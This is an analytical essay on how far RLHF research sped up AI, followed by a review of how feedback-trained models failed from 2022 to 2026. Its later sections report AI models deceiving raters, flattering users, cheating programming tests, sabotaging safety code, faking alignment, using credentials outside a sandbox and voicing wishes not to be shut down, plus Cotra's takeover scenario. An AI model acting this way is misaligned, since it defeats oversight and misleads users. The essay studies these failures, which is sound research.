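Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and he credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano called the figure unreasonable. He doubted that ChatGPT had raised even OpenAI's valuation by $10 billion, because the company also had GPT-4, the image generator DALL·E and the programming model Codex. He also suspected that Habryka's method would assign far too much credit overall. Anyone who credited ChatGPT with $10 billion would also have to credit large sums to the founding of OpenAI, the invention of the transformer and several decisions at Google, and the total might exceed all the variation in AI investment.

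Habryka estimated that investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new organisations and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on which products took off. So a quarter of the total, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on products. ChatGPT had to account for only 8% to 20% of that to be responsible for $10 billion of investment, and Habryka said that even 40% would not seem crazy.

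This removed much of the disagreement. Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, and said he would probably accept an increase of $10 billion, or 2% to 5% of such a large total. He also corrected his own statistical objection. The variances of independent influences add, so a hundred influences that each push investment up or down by $10 billion typically shift the total by only $100 billion. Many events can therefore each have as large an effect as Habryka attributed to ChatGPT.

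They still disagreed about how much sooner the extra investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Christiano guessed that a 2% to 5% increase in investment would bring AGI one to two weeks sooner, or less than a week sooner if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he thought AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

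Most of this gap comes from Habryka's assumption that the extra money would hasten AGI three to five times as much as ordinary AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards AGI and less towards applications. Multiplying Christiano's one to four weeks by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, which already covers Habryka's range. Habryka also gave some weight to the unlikely possibility that ChatGPT had transformed the race between companies. A 5% chance that it brought AGI forward by a year would add 2.6 weeks to the average. Neither man had data on either point, and Habryka said he was hugely uncertain about the multiplier.

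Another commenter thought Habryka's total was too high. If four large companies each invested $50 billion, with salaries of $300,000 and two dollars of equipment for every dollar of salary, each would be paying for about 55,000 people, when their whole workforces numbered roughly 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed $50 billion for the major companies together. A lower total could imply a larger effect than Christiano estimated. If the true total was $100 billion and ChatGPT really added $10 billion, the increase was 10%, and Christiano's own conversion would give four or five weeks instead of one or two. But Habryka had defended the $10 billion as a share of the total, and if both figures fall proportionally, the percentage stays the same.

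Christiano's comments also suggest a rough upper limit on how far ChatGPT brought AGI forward. He thought ChatGPT caused a stir because the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and that GPT-4 would probably have made people notice if ChatGPT had not. OpenAI released GPT-4 fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, so if GPT-4 would have set off the same reaction, ChatGPT brought a wave of investment forward by about that long. It brought AGI forward by less, because progress also depends on things the investment did not affect. The top of Habryka's range can therefore be right only if ChatGPT had a lasting effect.

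Habryka believed the research had sped up AI, but he worried more about the number of companies in the race than about timelines. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the existing AGI labs, and he expected their commitment to make regulation much harder. A commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors more, and that sudden advances could make the public more supportive of regulation. After reports that ChatGPT had 100 million users, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half.

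Christiano gave a much smaller estimate for his own work. In a footnote added long after the essay was published, he offered a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He placed himself among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but outside the top 10.

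This figure and Habryka's can both be right. If ChatGPT brought AGI forward by 12 weeks, RLHF deserves half the credit, and Christiano was responsible for a tenth of RLHF's part, then his share is about four days. An estimate of a few days for one person's contribution doesn't show how much effect the method as a whole had.

### What human feedback added to ChatGPT

Habryka overstated the case when he said that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, because OpenAI had meanwhile trained a better underlying model, GPT-3.5. A fairer test is to compare text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which were both built on GPT-3.5. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI eventually disclosed that it had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate demonstrations written by people and model outputs that labelers had scored 7 out of 7, and had trained text-davinci-003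 with reinforcement learning against a reward model.

Soon after text-davinci-003 was released on 28 November 2022, Scale compared it with text-davinci-002. Scale had supplied the human feedback for the newer model and so had an interest in the result. In Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, both models sorted 250 restaurant and shop reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 got 87.2% right and text-davinci-002 got 91.6%, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, the newer model's accuracy was more than 30% higher. It was also much better at writing rhyming poems, but its one-sentence summaries averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002.

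Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, ran a broader test on nine kinds of language-understanding task. Text-davinci-003 did about as well as text-davinci-002 on most of them and worse on two, judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. In identifying customers' opinions of particular laptop features, text-davinci-002 scored 86.4% and text-davinci-003 scored 83.8% without examples. With three examples, they scored 85.4% and 85.9%. Ye and colleagues concluded that RLHF mainly makes a model's responses more like a person's and adds little to its understanding of a task.

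These results support Christiano's view that reinforcement learning made a modest difference, but they are weaker evidence about human feedback in general, because text-davinci-002 had also learned from labelers' ratings. One commenter wondered whether some of the top-rated outputs it imitated had come from a model trained with reinforcement learning, in which case it would have gained some of the benefit indirectly. OpenAI also warned that models trained by the same method might have learned from different data. So the comparison shows roughly what a reward model and reinforcement learning add to imitation of highly rated text.

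Users' impressions varied. One commenter who had worked with these models most days for a year noticed a large improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less obvious one after that. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* withdrew an earlier claim that RLHF had caused some odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, after OpenAI disclosed that the model hadn't been trained with reinforcement learning. If a close observer could make that mistake, RLHF can't have produced behaviour very different from that of the training OpenAI had actually used. But another commenter, who had repeatedly tried to get good dialogue out of text-davinci-002 without much success, found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out.

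Christiano thought the packaging mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users, whereas it had aimed its earlier models at software developers, and anyone could easily try ChatGPT. A commenter agreed that most of the excitement came from a free and convenient chat window, and guessed that combining imitation with clever prompts would have impressed journalists and investors about as much. OpenAI's staff did not regard ChatGPT as a breakthrough. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an oral history that *MIT Technology Review* published in March 2023, Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, said the company hadn't wanted to oversell it as a big fundamental advance. He described its method as similar to InstructGPT's and said that training on conversations had helped a lot.

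Text-davinci-002 had been available for months without causing a sensation. It had neither the chat window nor the reinforcement learning, so this fits both explanations. Text-davinci-003 had the reinforcement learning but no chat window. It came out only two days before ChatGPT, so nobody can know how popular it would have become on its own.

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing, known by the code name Sydney, which insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Microsoft had unintentionally tested the next best alternative to RLHF and got a product that he called economically unviable. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

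The argument depends on Gwern's guess, and even if he was right, Microsoft may simply have done the supervised training badly. A commenter pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither was trained with RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and some users published pages to steer it. Habryka acknowledged that poor data might be the explanation, though he was sceptical. He offered to bet that with more supervised training alone, Sydney would still make much worse errors than ChatGPT.

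The argument over Sydney did expose a weakness in the case for text-davinci-002. Scores on ordinary tasks measure average performance, but a company releasing a chatbot worries about the worst things hostile users can get it to write. One commenter argued that a small difference in accuracy may be a poor guide to how profitable two models will be once people start abusing them. Another guessed that RLHF improves good responses only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones, and that decisions to release a product depend largely on the latter. The published comparisons did not measure how well the models avoided bad responses. Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well is therefore well supported for ordinary tasks, but much less so for the embarrassing failures that had ruined earlier chatbots.

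### If someone else would have done it

One commenter argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF did neither harm nor good if other people would have developed it anyway, and was harmful if they would not have, because it advanced capabilities.

Christiano rejected both halves of the argument. He replied that doing things sooner and differently matters a lot, and is the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering. By the commenter's reasoning, he argued, even scaling up language models would have no effect on AGI, since people would eventually have done it for other purposes. He added that if RLHF did speed up capabilities, that is a downside to weigh against the benefits, and doesn't by itself show that the benefits were outweighed.

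He is right that inevitability doesn't eliminate the effect, but it limits both the harm and the benefit to what came from having the method sooner. If safety researchers produced a working method two years before anyone else would have, they gave AI companies at most a two-year start in selling assistants and alignment research at most a two-year start on whatever comes after RLHF.

The harm and the benefit need not be equal, though, because a head start matters more at some times than at others. Christiano said that his team did the work before it was commercially important, and that companies would have done it later, once it was. If language models in 2019 were too weak to sell however they were trained, having the method early did little harm, and it still helped if researchers could use those years to study harder methods. He also hoped to steer companies, before they settled on something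 cruder, towards a cleaner technique that lets people change what the system is rewarded for.

He conceded that much of this benefit did not arrive. Models too weak to sell were also too weak for most of the research he had hoped to start early. Most of the follow-up work went poorly with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on ideas suited to smaller models. He called this the most compelling argument against his work having had much impact. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models the size of Curie, one of GPT-3's smaller versions, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

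It is harder to establish whether anyone else was close to RLHF. Habryka wrote that in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF except Anthropic, which consisted largely of the same people. The gap was almost two and a half years, since GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, which strengthens his point. But several groups worked out at about the same time how to train models to follow instructions by imitation alone, so someone was going to make language models easier to use, perhaps with a somewhat worse method.

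Christiano's main example of a likely replacement was John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. TeamDay's profile *John Schulman* credits Schulman with inventing proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that InstructGPT used. Christiano thought Schulman would have moved to language models after GPT-3's success anyway and done RLHF or something equally good. This didn't convince Habryka, because Schulman was himself concerned about safety and might have stayed away if people had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka said RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano would be more convincing.

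Schulman later said, in a remark TeamDay quotes, that with full hindsight a few people could probably have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. This suggests that a lack of know-how held the field back more than a lack of hardware, so people who supplied know-how early could have brought the dates forward by more than Christiano's small percentages imply. It also suggests that a small group anywhere might have found the same things.

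Habryka also complained of inconsistency. He said that in the two years before ChatGPT he had often argued that RLHF would remove a bottleneck to commercial use. The people he argued with had denied this, and had also said the work would probably not happen without them. In his view, they could not now excuse the commercial effect by saying that others would have done the same work. Christiano answered that he, at least, had always expected someone to do RLHF eventually. The complaint is fair against anyone who takes credit for the benefits of the work but says the harms would have happened anyway.

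### Whether a delay would have helped

Christiano also questioned whether holding RLHF back would have been good even if it had slowed AI down. He thought RLHF made AI more useful, which attracted money, but didn't increase the abilities that make AI dangerous. He compared trying to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes would hurt more and the public would oppose new ones. That might keep taxes down, but it would make each tax more harmful.

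His other argument was that slower progress now leads to faster progress later. Without RLHF, people would take longer to realise what language models can do, then rush to catch up. Suppose companies would pay up to $10 billion for a training run once they understood what it could produce. If they are spending $9 billion when they find out, spending can rise by only a ninth. If they are spending $1 billion, it can rise tenfold within a year or two, and AI may pass through its most dangerous stage before anyone can study it. Christiano said he would much prefer the first system able to transform society to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. He expected such effects to cancel most of the benefit of a delay.

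Christiano's argument assumes that the rush comes once people understand what AI can do. A commenter asked whether it would be better for everyone to agree at that point not to rush. Christiano didn't expect that to happen, but someone with more faith in regulation would value a delay more, because governments could use the extra time to prepare. His argument also applies much less to anything that slows research permanently than to postponing a public awakening that would happen anyway.

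He also thought that time early in AI development was worth less than time later on. He expected most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers had systems that were close to being dangerous and could watch them deceive people or exploit their rewards. In the later footnote he added that causing a ChatGPT-style awakening a week earlier did no major harm, and might even have been good, because so little was being done each week in 2018 to reduce the risk.

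Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, returned to the subject and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He wrote that RLHF had played a crucial role in ChatGPT's launch and so had helped start a furious race towards superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Nielsen thinks the power of such AI is a greater danger than people failing to control it, which was Christiano and Habryka's main worry, because even an obedient superintelligence could help a cult design a virus or a state dominate its neighbours. On this view, alignment research doesn't make up for the acceleration it causes even when it succeeds, since companies get a better product and the world remains just as vulnerable to what the product can do. He would prefer work that strengthens institutions and defences outside the AI companies.

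Nielsen doesn't estimate how much sooner superintelligence will come because of RLHF, or examine whether others would have developed RLHF anyway. His argument is about how bad any given acceleration would be, and it can't show that the acceleration was large. A reader who accepts both his view of the danger and Christiano's estimate of a few days' acceleration would regret the work only a little.

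### Research that takes a fixed number of years

The strongest reason for objecting to even a small acceleration came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In 2022 he criticised researchers who defended their work by saying that it advanced alignment more than capabilities. He thought most such work did more harm than good, because adding people cannot speed up some kinds of research.

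He illustrated this with a deliberately simple model. Suppose aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. A team of 180 could finish them in five years, and 1,800 people could finish them in ten even if only a tenth of them worked on the right things, and only half the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, and adding researchers can't speed them up.

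If AGI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. Suppose that a line of research completes all 900 of the parallel person-years but brings AGI two years closer. The project then fails because only 24 years are left for work that takes 25, even though the usual accounting would rate solving nine-tenths of the problem for an 8% loss of time as very worthwhile.

Soares said that, as a rule of thumb, observing how current systems behave is easier to divide among many people than developing new concepts and theories, which takes a long time however many researchers work on it. As examples of slow theoretical work, he cited Einstein's general relativity and fields of mathematics that advanced only when a new generation grew up with better ideas. He did not discuss RLHF by name, but by his rule most experimental work on human feedback would be easier to divide.

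His model can also put the estimates from 2023 on a common scale. In his example, a 16-week acceleration would not be fatal, because it would use up less than a third of the spare year. But nobody knows how much time there is to spare. Suppose the margin is equally likely to be anything from ten years too little to ten years too much. Losing 16 weeks would then turn success into failure with a probability of about 1.5%. The probability is about 0.8% for 8 weeks, 0.1% to 0.4% for Christiano's one to four weeks, and about 0.05% for four days. When failure may mean human extinction, an added 1.5% risk is terrible, and the research would have to improve the chances of success by more than that to be worth it.

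It might have done so if RLHF was an early step in one of the long chains. Christiano argued for building it first on the grounds that work on harder methods could not start without it. If his team's work allowed such a chain to begin six months earlier, it gained more of the scarce kind of time than even Habryka thought ChatGPT had taken away. His admission that the follow-up work had to wait for larger models makes this less likely, though some of what researchers learned in the meantime may have saved time later.

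The numbers reflect a disagreement about what alignment research requires. Soares imagined a researcher objecting that as AGI approaches, many more talented people will work on alignment, with more money and real systems to study. He answered that this would add many researcher-years but perhaps only a handful of calendar years. Christiano's position is close to the objection. A week in 2018 was worth much less than a week just before AGI if the crucial work consists of experiments on nearly dangerous systems. But if it consists of slow conceptual progress, every week counts about equally and the early ones were wasted. The model assumes the four 25-year pieces, and Soares supported this assumption with examples from the history of science, not a measurement.

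Soares also thought that mainstream research is less likely to shorten the time to AGI by much, because someone else would often have had the same idea a few months or years later. He thought unusual research is more likely to shorten it a lot if it does so at all. Christiano's argument is similar. One reader of Soares's text warned that this sort of reasoning can support any conclusion, since most of the ways a project might help alignment lie in the future, and people naturally want to conclude that their own work does good.

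By 2024 most alignment researchers did not think a project should be ruled out because it might advance capabilities. In the survey that *The case for a negative alignment tax* draws on, about 70% of the grant-funded respondents somewhat or strongly disagreed that alignment research should not be done if it has some probability of also advancing capabilities. These respondents had predicted considerably more hostility to capabilities work among their colleagues than the survey found.

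The result is weak evidence about RLHF in particular. Almost any useful research has some probability of advancing capabilities, so the statement is an extreme position. Soares would presumably have disagreed with it, since he wrote that he was not condemning all alignment research that carries this risk, and he favoured some theoretical work that did. A researcher could agree with the 70% and still think perfecting human feedback for language models had been a mistake.

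### Reasoning models and what they owe to RLHF

The 2023 estimates are about chatbots. Since then, much of the progress in AI has come from reasoning models, which also learn through reinforcement learning. If RLHF made these models possible sooner, it may have sped up AI more than either Christiano or Habryka allowed for, because reasoning models improved in mathematics and programming as well as in how they behave.

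The two kinds of training differ mainly in where the reward comes from. Christiano recalled that OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models required a lot of new software to train them at scale, and people who had built it once were better prepared to do it again with a different reward.

But RLHF's particular contribution was the learned reward, which automatic checks make unnecessary. Schulman developed the algorithm for reinforcement learning in general, not for RLHF. A commenter on the article *Dispelling misconceptions about RLHF* (2025) added that RLHF's methods are not enough to train a reasoning model, because the developer has to reward the final answer and leave the model to work out the reasoning that leads to it. The commenter thought this was much harder to get working, which would help explain why reasoning models came years later. This explanation comes only from an anonymous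 forum comment, but OpenAI did have reinforcement learning running on language models in 2019 and did not release its first reasoning model, o1, until 2024.

RLHF probably saved some time here by giving engineers practice and showing that reinforcement learning could improve a large language model without wrecking it. But AlphaZero had already shown how far a system could go by training on results that a computer can check, and researchers who wanted better mathematics and code had an obvious reason to try the same with language models. Lambert, writing in 2026, describes RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT as making models easier to use, with more direct answers in a better style. That commercial contribution fits Christiano's view that RLHF affected progress mainly through the money it attracted. The money then paid for the computing on which companies trained their reasoning models, so even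 this indirect effect depends on Habryka's question of how much of the investment would have come anyway, and how soon.

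## 2022 to 2026: how feedback-trained models have failed

ChatGPT's success brought models trained on human feedback to a very large public. By April 2025, 500 million people were using it each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Researchers no longer had to guess how such models fail, because users and testers could observe the failures directly. Ajeya Cotra in 2022 and Casper and colleagues in 2023 had described what to expect before most of that evidence existed.

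### Two forecasts

Cotra imagined a company that trains one powerful model, called Alex, to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict large amounts of data and to imitate people working at a computer. It is then trained by reinforcement learning on many kinds of difficult tasks, with rewards based on human judgments and automatic measures such as game scores. Cotra assumed that this recipe would produce a system able to do research on its own, and to defeat humanity if it tried. She also assumed that the company would keep making Alex more capable, and that its safety work would consist of testing the model and training away any bad behaviour it found. She made the last two assumptions to simplify the argument, without claiming they were true. She thought that if all three held, an AI takeover was more likely than not.

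Cotra's argument starts from mistakes in the rewards. People sometimes give high ratings to flattery, to false answers they already believe, or to work that only looks finished. Alex, the model in her scenario, understands that it is in training and knows its raters well enough to recognise when they will make these mistakes. A model that deceives only when doing so raises its reward and nobody will notice gets more reward than one that is always honest, so training reinforces selective deceit. Cotra called this "playing the training game".

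The deceit does little damage in the laboratory. After release, many copies of Alex do research faster than people can follow, and people can judge only crude results, such as whether profits are rising. A system that pursues reward would gain most by seizing control of whatever sets the reward. A system with some other goal would also do better outside human control, and it would have behaved the same way in training. If the company caught and punished a failed attempt, Alex might learn to avoid only the acts that people can still punish afterwards, which would not include a successful coup.

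In the *Appendices* to this argument, Cotra explains why she expected the obvious fixes to be inadequate. Better-informed raters would still have blind spots. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, with its best scholars as judges, complete honesty would not have earned the highest score. More varied tasks and raters would make Alex less sure who was judging it, so it might manipulate people less often. But the variety would also give it practice at working out what each new situation rewards.

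She said she would change her mind if researchers showed that a model has some ability, rewarded it for using that ability, and correctly predicted that it would do some particular other thing instead. They would have to succeed many times. She expected to learn little from experiments on the models of 2022, which did not understand their own situation well enough to play the training game. This is a weakness of the argument, because for some years almost no result could count against it.

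One machine-learning researcher replied that such training had roughly no chance of producing a system that could do research unaided, because good feedback on long projects is rare and difficult to give. That objection looks weaker now. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing. Christiano's doubts have held up better. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he wrote that the existing arguments make it plausible that a model will deceive its trainers despite simple countermeasures, but aren't strong enough to put the probability at 90% rather than 50%. He added that almost all of these arguments apply only to systems beyond human ability, and that it isn't clear how far beyond.

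In their survey, Casper and colleagues list 23 problems with RLHF. They call 13 tractable, meaning that better RLHF could address them, and 10 fundamental, meaning that a full solution would need a method other than RLHF. The tractable problems include careless raters, unrepresentative raters and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The fundamental ones include tasks too hard for people to judge, raters whom a model can fool, and policies that fail in deployment even though every reward in training was correct. Casper and colleagues call the division soft. For example, they classify careless mistakes as tractable because developers can reduce them but not eliminate them.

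One of the fundamental problems comes from the formula that turns choices into rewards. A comparison records which response is better but not by how much. In the survey's example, action A is always worth 1. Action B is worth 10, but raters notice this only 40% of the time and otherwise score it at zero. They prefer A in 60% of comparisons, even though their own scores for B average 4. The formula can also hide rare disasters. Suppose an action is slightly better than the alternative in 99 cases out of 100 and disastrous in the other, and the reward model can't tell the cases apart. Raters choose the action 99% of the time, so its reward ends up 4.6 higher than the alternative's, whether the hundredth case loses an hour's work or a hospital's records.

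### Pleasing the rater

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear sycophancy. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

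The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the main reward favours a candid answer by 1 point and two new signals each favour a flattering answer by 2 points. If one new signal gets 20% of the total weight and the main reward keeps the rest, the candid answer still scores 0.4 points higher. If both new signals get 20% each, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher.

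The new model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. Casper and colleagues had warned two years earlier that when developers use human approval both to train a model and to evaluate it, the evaluation tends to miss whatever the training got wrong.

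In one respect the episode supports Christiano's argument about low-stakes settings. OpenAI noticed a fault, reversed it within days and changed its tests. But the correction depended on people judging the model by something other than whether users liked it. A milder version that pleased users and alarmed nobody could have stayed in place. The delay was also not harmless for everyone, since OpenAI acknowledges that many people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

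The episode is also weaker evidence about RLHF as OpenAI practised it in 2022. Paid labelers then followed instructions and researchers checked their work, whereas users press a button only if they feel like it. Casper and colleagues note that sycophancy also occurs in models without feedback training, and that RLHF fails to remove it and sometimes makes it worse.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers harder to catch. They used two-choice questions about long stories and programming problems whose solutions a computer could check. For each task, they first trained a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate good answers, then applied reinforcement learning. On the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on general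 preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. On the programming task, a program earned reward by passing the two easiest tests, which stood in for a hurried human checker.

Then 35 people judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each and access to the story, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. They approved of answers from the model after reinforcement learning 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though it was hardly any more accurate, and they were worse at telling whether its answers were correct.

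| Task | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first of these experiments, people did worse than chance. On the reading task, they also marked more wrong answers as certainly correct, though Wen and colleagues advise caution because the payment scheme discouraged people from admitting they were unsure. Lack of effort doesn't explain the results, because people used the full three minutes on the reading answers for both models and spent slightly longer on the later model's programs than on the earlier one's.

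Both versions of the model made up evidence. Before reinforcement learning, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and afterwards it included plausible statistics. The programs became more tangled, so the students stopped trying to understand them and relied on a few simple tests of their own, which wrong programs now often passed.

Other researchers cited this paper as proof that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had meant to build on the experiment, but found that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to the code, which cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, although the average story had about 5,000. As a result, the model couldn't have worked out the right answer to about 86% to 88%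 of the questions. The reward model never saw the story, so training could only improve how convincing an answer sounded.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences. They gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during reinforcement learning, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text mattered a great deal. They did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two versions. Cut-off text also affected about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the programming result.

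*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply defending *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, written by that paper's authors. They say that many developers cut long inputs to save computing. They also say that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because busy people can't check a long document for every answer. The second point has some merit, since raters who can't check the facts are the case that Casper and colleagues call fundamental. But that case is worrying when the model knows more than its raters, and here the model had no more information than the reward model. The reading experiments therefore show that training on approval improves persuasion when it can't improve accuracy. They don't show that a model which could give the right answer would learn to mislead instead, and the rerun suggests that it wouldn't. The programming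 result is better evidence of that danger.

### Good conduct that did not carry over

A model can also behave well where people trained it to and badly elsewhere. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment on reward hacking, or earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The researchers gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew allowed such cheating. One trick was to end the program early with the signal for success, so that it appeared to pass every test.

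The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers had it work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, it reasoned in roughly half of its answers about how to appear aligned while having other goals.

The researchers then gave the model safety training with human feedback, using ordinary chat-style prompts. It behaved well in tests that resembled chats but continued to misbehave on agentic tasks, in which a model acts on its own by writing code or using other software. An average can hide such a gap. If agentic tasks make up 2% of a test and the model misbehaves in 12% of them, its overall rate of misbehavior is only 0.24%. If customers later use the model for agentic work half the time, the rate rises to 6%.

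This is a clear case of distributional shift, and it fits the part of Cotra's forecast in which training removes bad behaviour only where testers look. It is weaker evidence for her explanation, because the model may have been hiding its aims during the chats, or it may have learned separate habits for conversation and programming with no plan connecting them. The misbehaviour came from rewards that a computer had checked, and human feedback then failed to fully remove it. Because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose the vulnerable tasks, the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in models that companies release.

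Jailbreaks deliberately exploit the same gap with prompts unlike those in safety training. The theorem on prompting suggests that making a bad behaviour rare will not be enough to stop them. Anthropic doesn't rely on training alone. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in those fields must apply for access to Mythos.

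### Better conduct on average

Models have nevertheless become better behaved in many respects. InstructGPT already made things up about half as often as GPT-3, and some recent improvements are larger. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine them. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model.

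Mythos 5.2 broke rules one-twelfth as often as Mythos 5 in scenarios that gave both models the chance to do so, although it was the more capable model. That drop is too large to dismiss, and anyone who expected more capable models to break rules more often has to explain it.

This result is still far from a worst-case guarantee. If an agent behaved in real work as it did in the tests, and each opportunity for a breach were independent, Mythos 5.2 would have an even chance of at least one breach after 22 opportunities. Mythos 5 would probably commit one within two. A company that runs thousands of agents should expect breaches from either model. The figure also does not measure how serious the worst breaches would be, and it covers only one kind of act in the situations that Anthropic thought to build.

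Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In an extreme case, Mythos 5.2 might never misbehave when it suspected a test, and otherwise misbehave 39% of the time, as Mythos 5 did overall. If it suspected a test in 92% of scenarios, it would score 3.1%, but the whole improvement would disappear in real use. The figures don't show that this happened. A model may suspect a test without changing its behaviour, and one that writes its suspicion down at least gives its overseers a warning. But Cotra's argument is about a model that behaves well when it thinks people are watching, so good results are weaker evidence against her argument when the model often suspects a test.

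Developers also train such models on other AI systems' judgments and on automatic checks, and the published rates don't separate these effects from those of human feedback. Neither the earlier 39% nor the later fall can therefore be attributed to human feedback alone. The fall does show that developers can greatly reduce a bad behaviour once they know about it and can test for it. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, and a chat-only test would have missed the sabotage in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment.

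### Whether imitation would have been safer

Several of these failures depend on a system searching for whatever earns a high reward, which raises the question of whether Christiano should have chosen a different baseline. In early 2023, commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* made the case for a model that only imitates human examples and for a plain text predictor given a prompt that makes a useful continuation likely.

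One commenter argued that a plain predictor has learned roughly how the world is, so its output should be about as safe as what ordinarily happens in the world, and that feedback disturbs this. Training a model to be more polite, for instance, also changes whatever the model connects with politeness, and nobody can foresee all the effects. The commenter also thought that feedback makes models more likely to play characters who pursue goals, and cited Anthropic's finding that feedback-trained models more often expressed a wish not to be shut down.

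Another commenter argued that a pure predictor has no goals of its own. If it writes a liar's words, the character is lying, not the predictor, and researchers may be able to examine the predictor without being deceived. A model that feedback has made deceptive could also have learned to resist examination.

Christiano replied that almost all the changes these critics described also appear when a model learns from human demonstrations. He couldn't see which safety property a model loses when it predicts people giving demonstrations in a laboratory instead of people writing on the internet. A plain predictor also has to do something useful, and he worried more about the prompts that would make it very capable, such as asking it to continue a text by a future superhuman AI or to name the action that leads to some result. He thought this approach was radically less safe than predicting demonstrations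 and, if it worked, would have nearly all the same difficulties as RLHF. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic had found large models with no human-feedback training expressing much the same wish not to be shut down.

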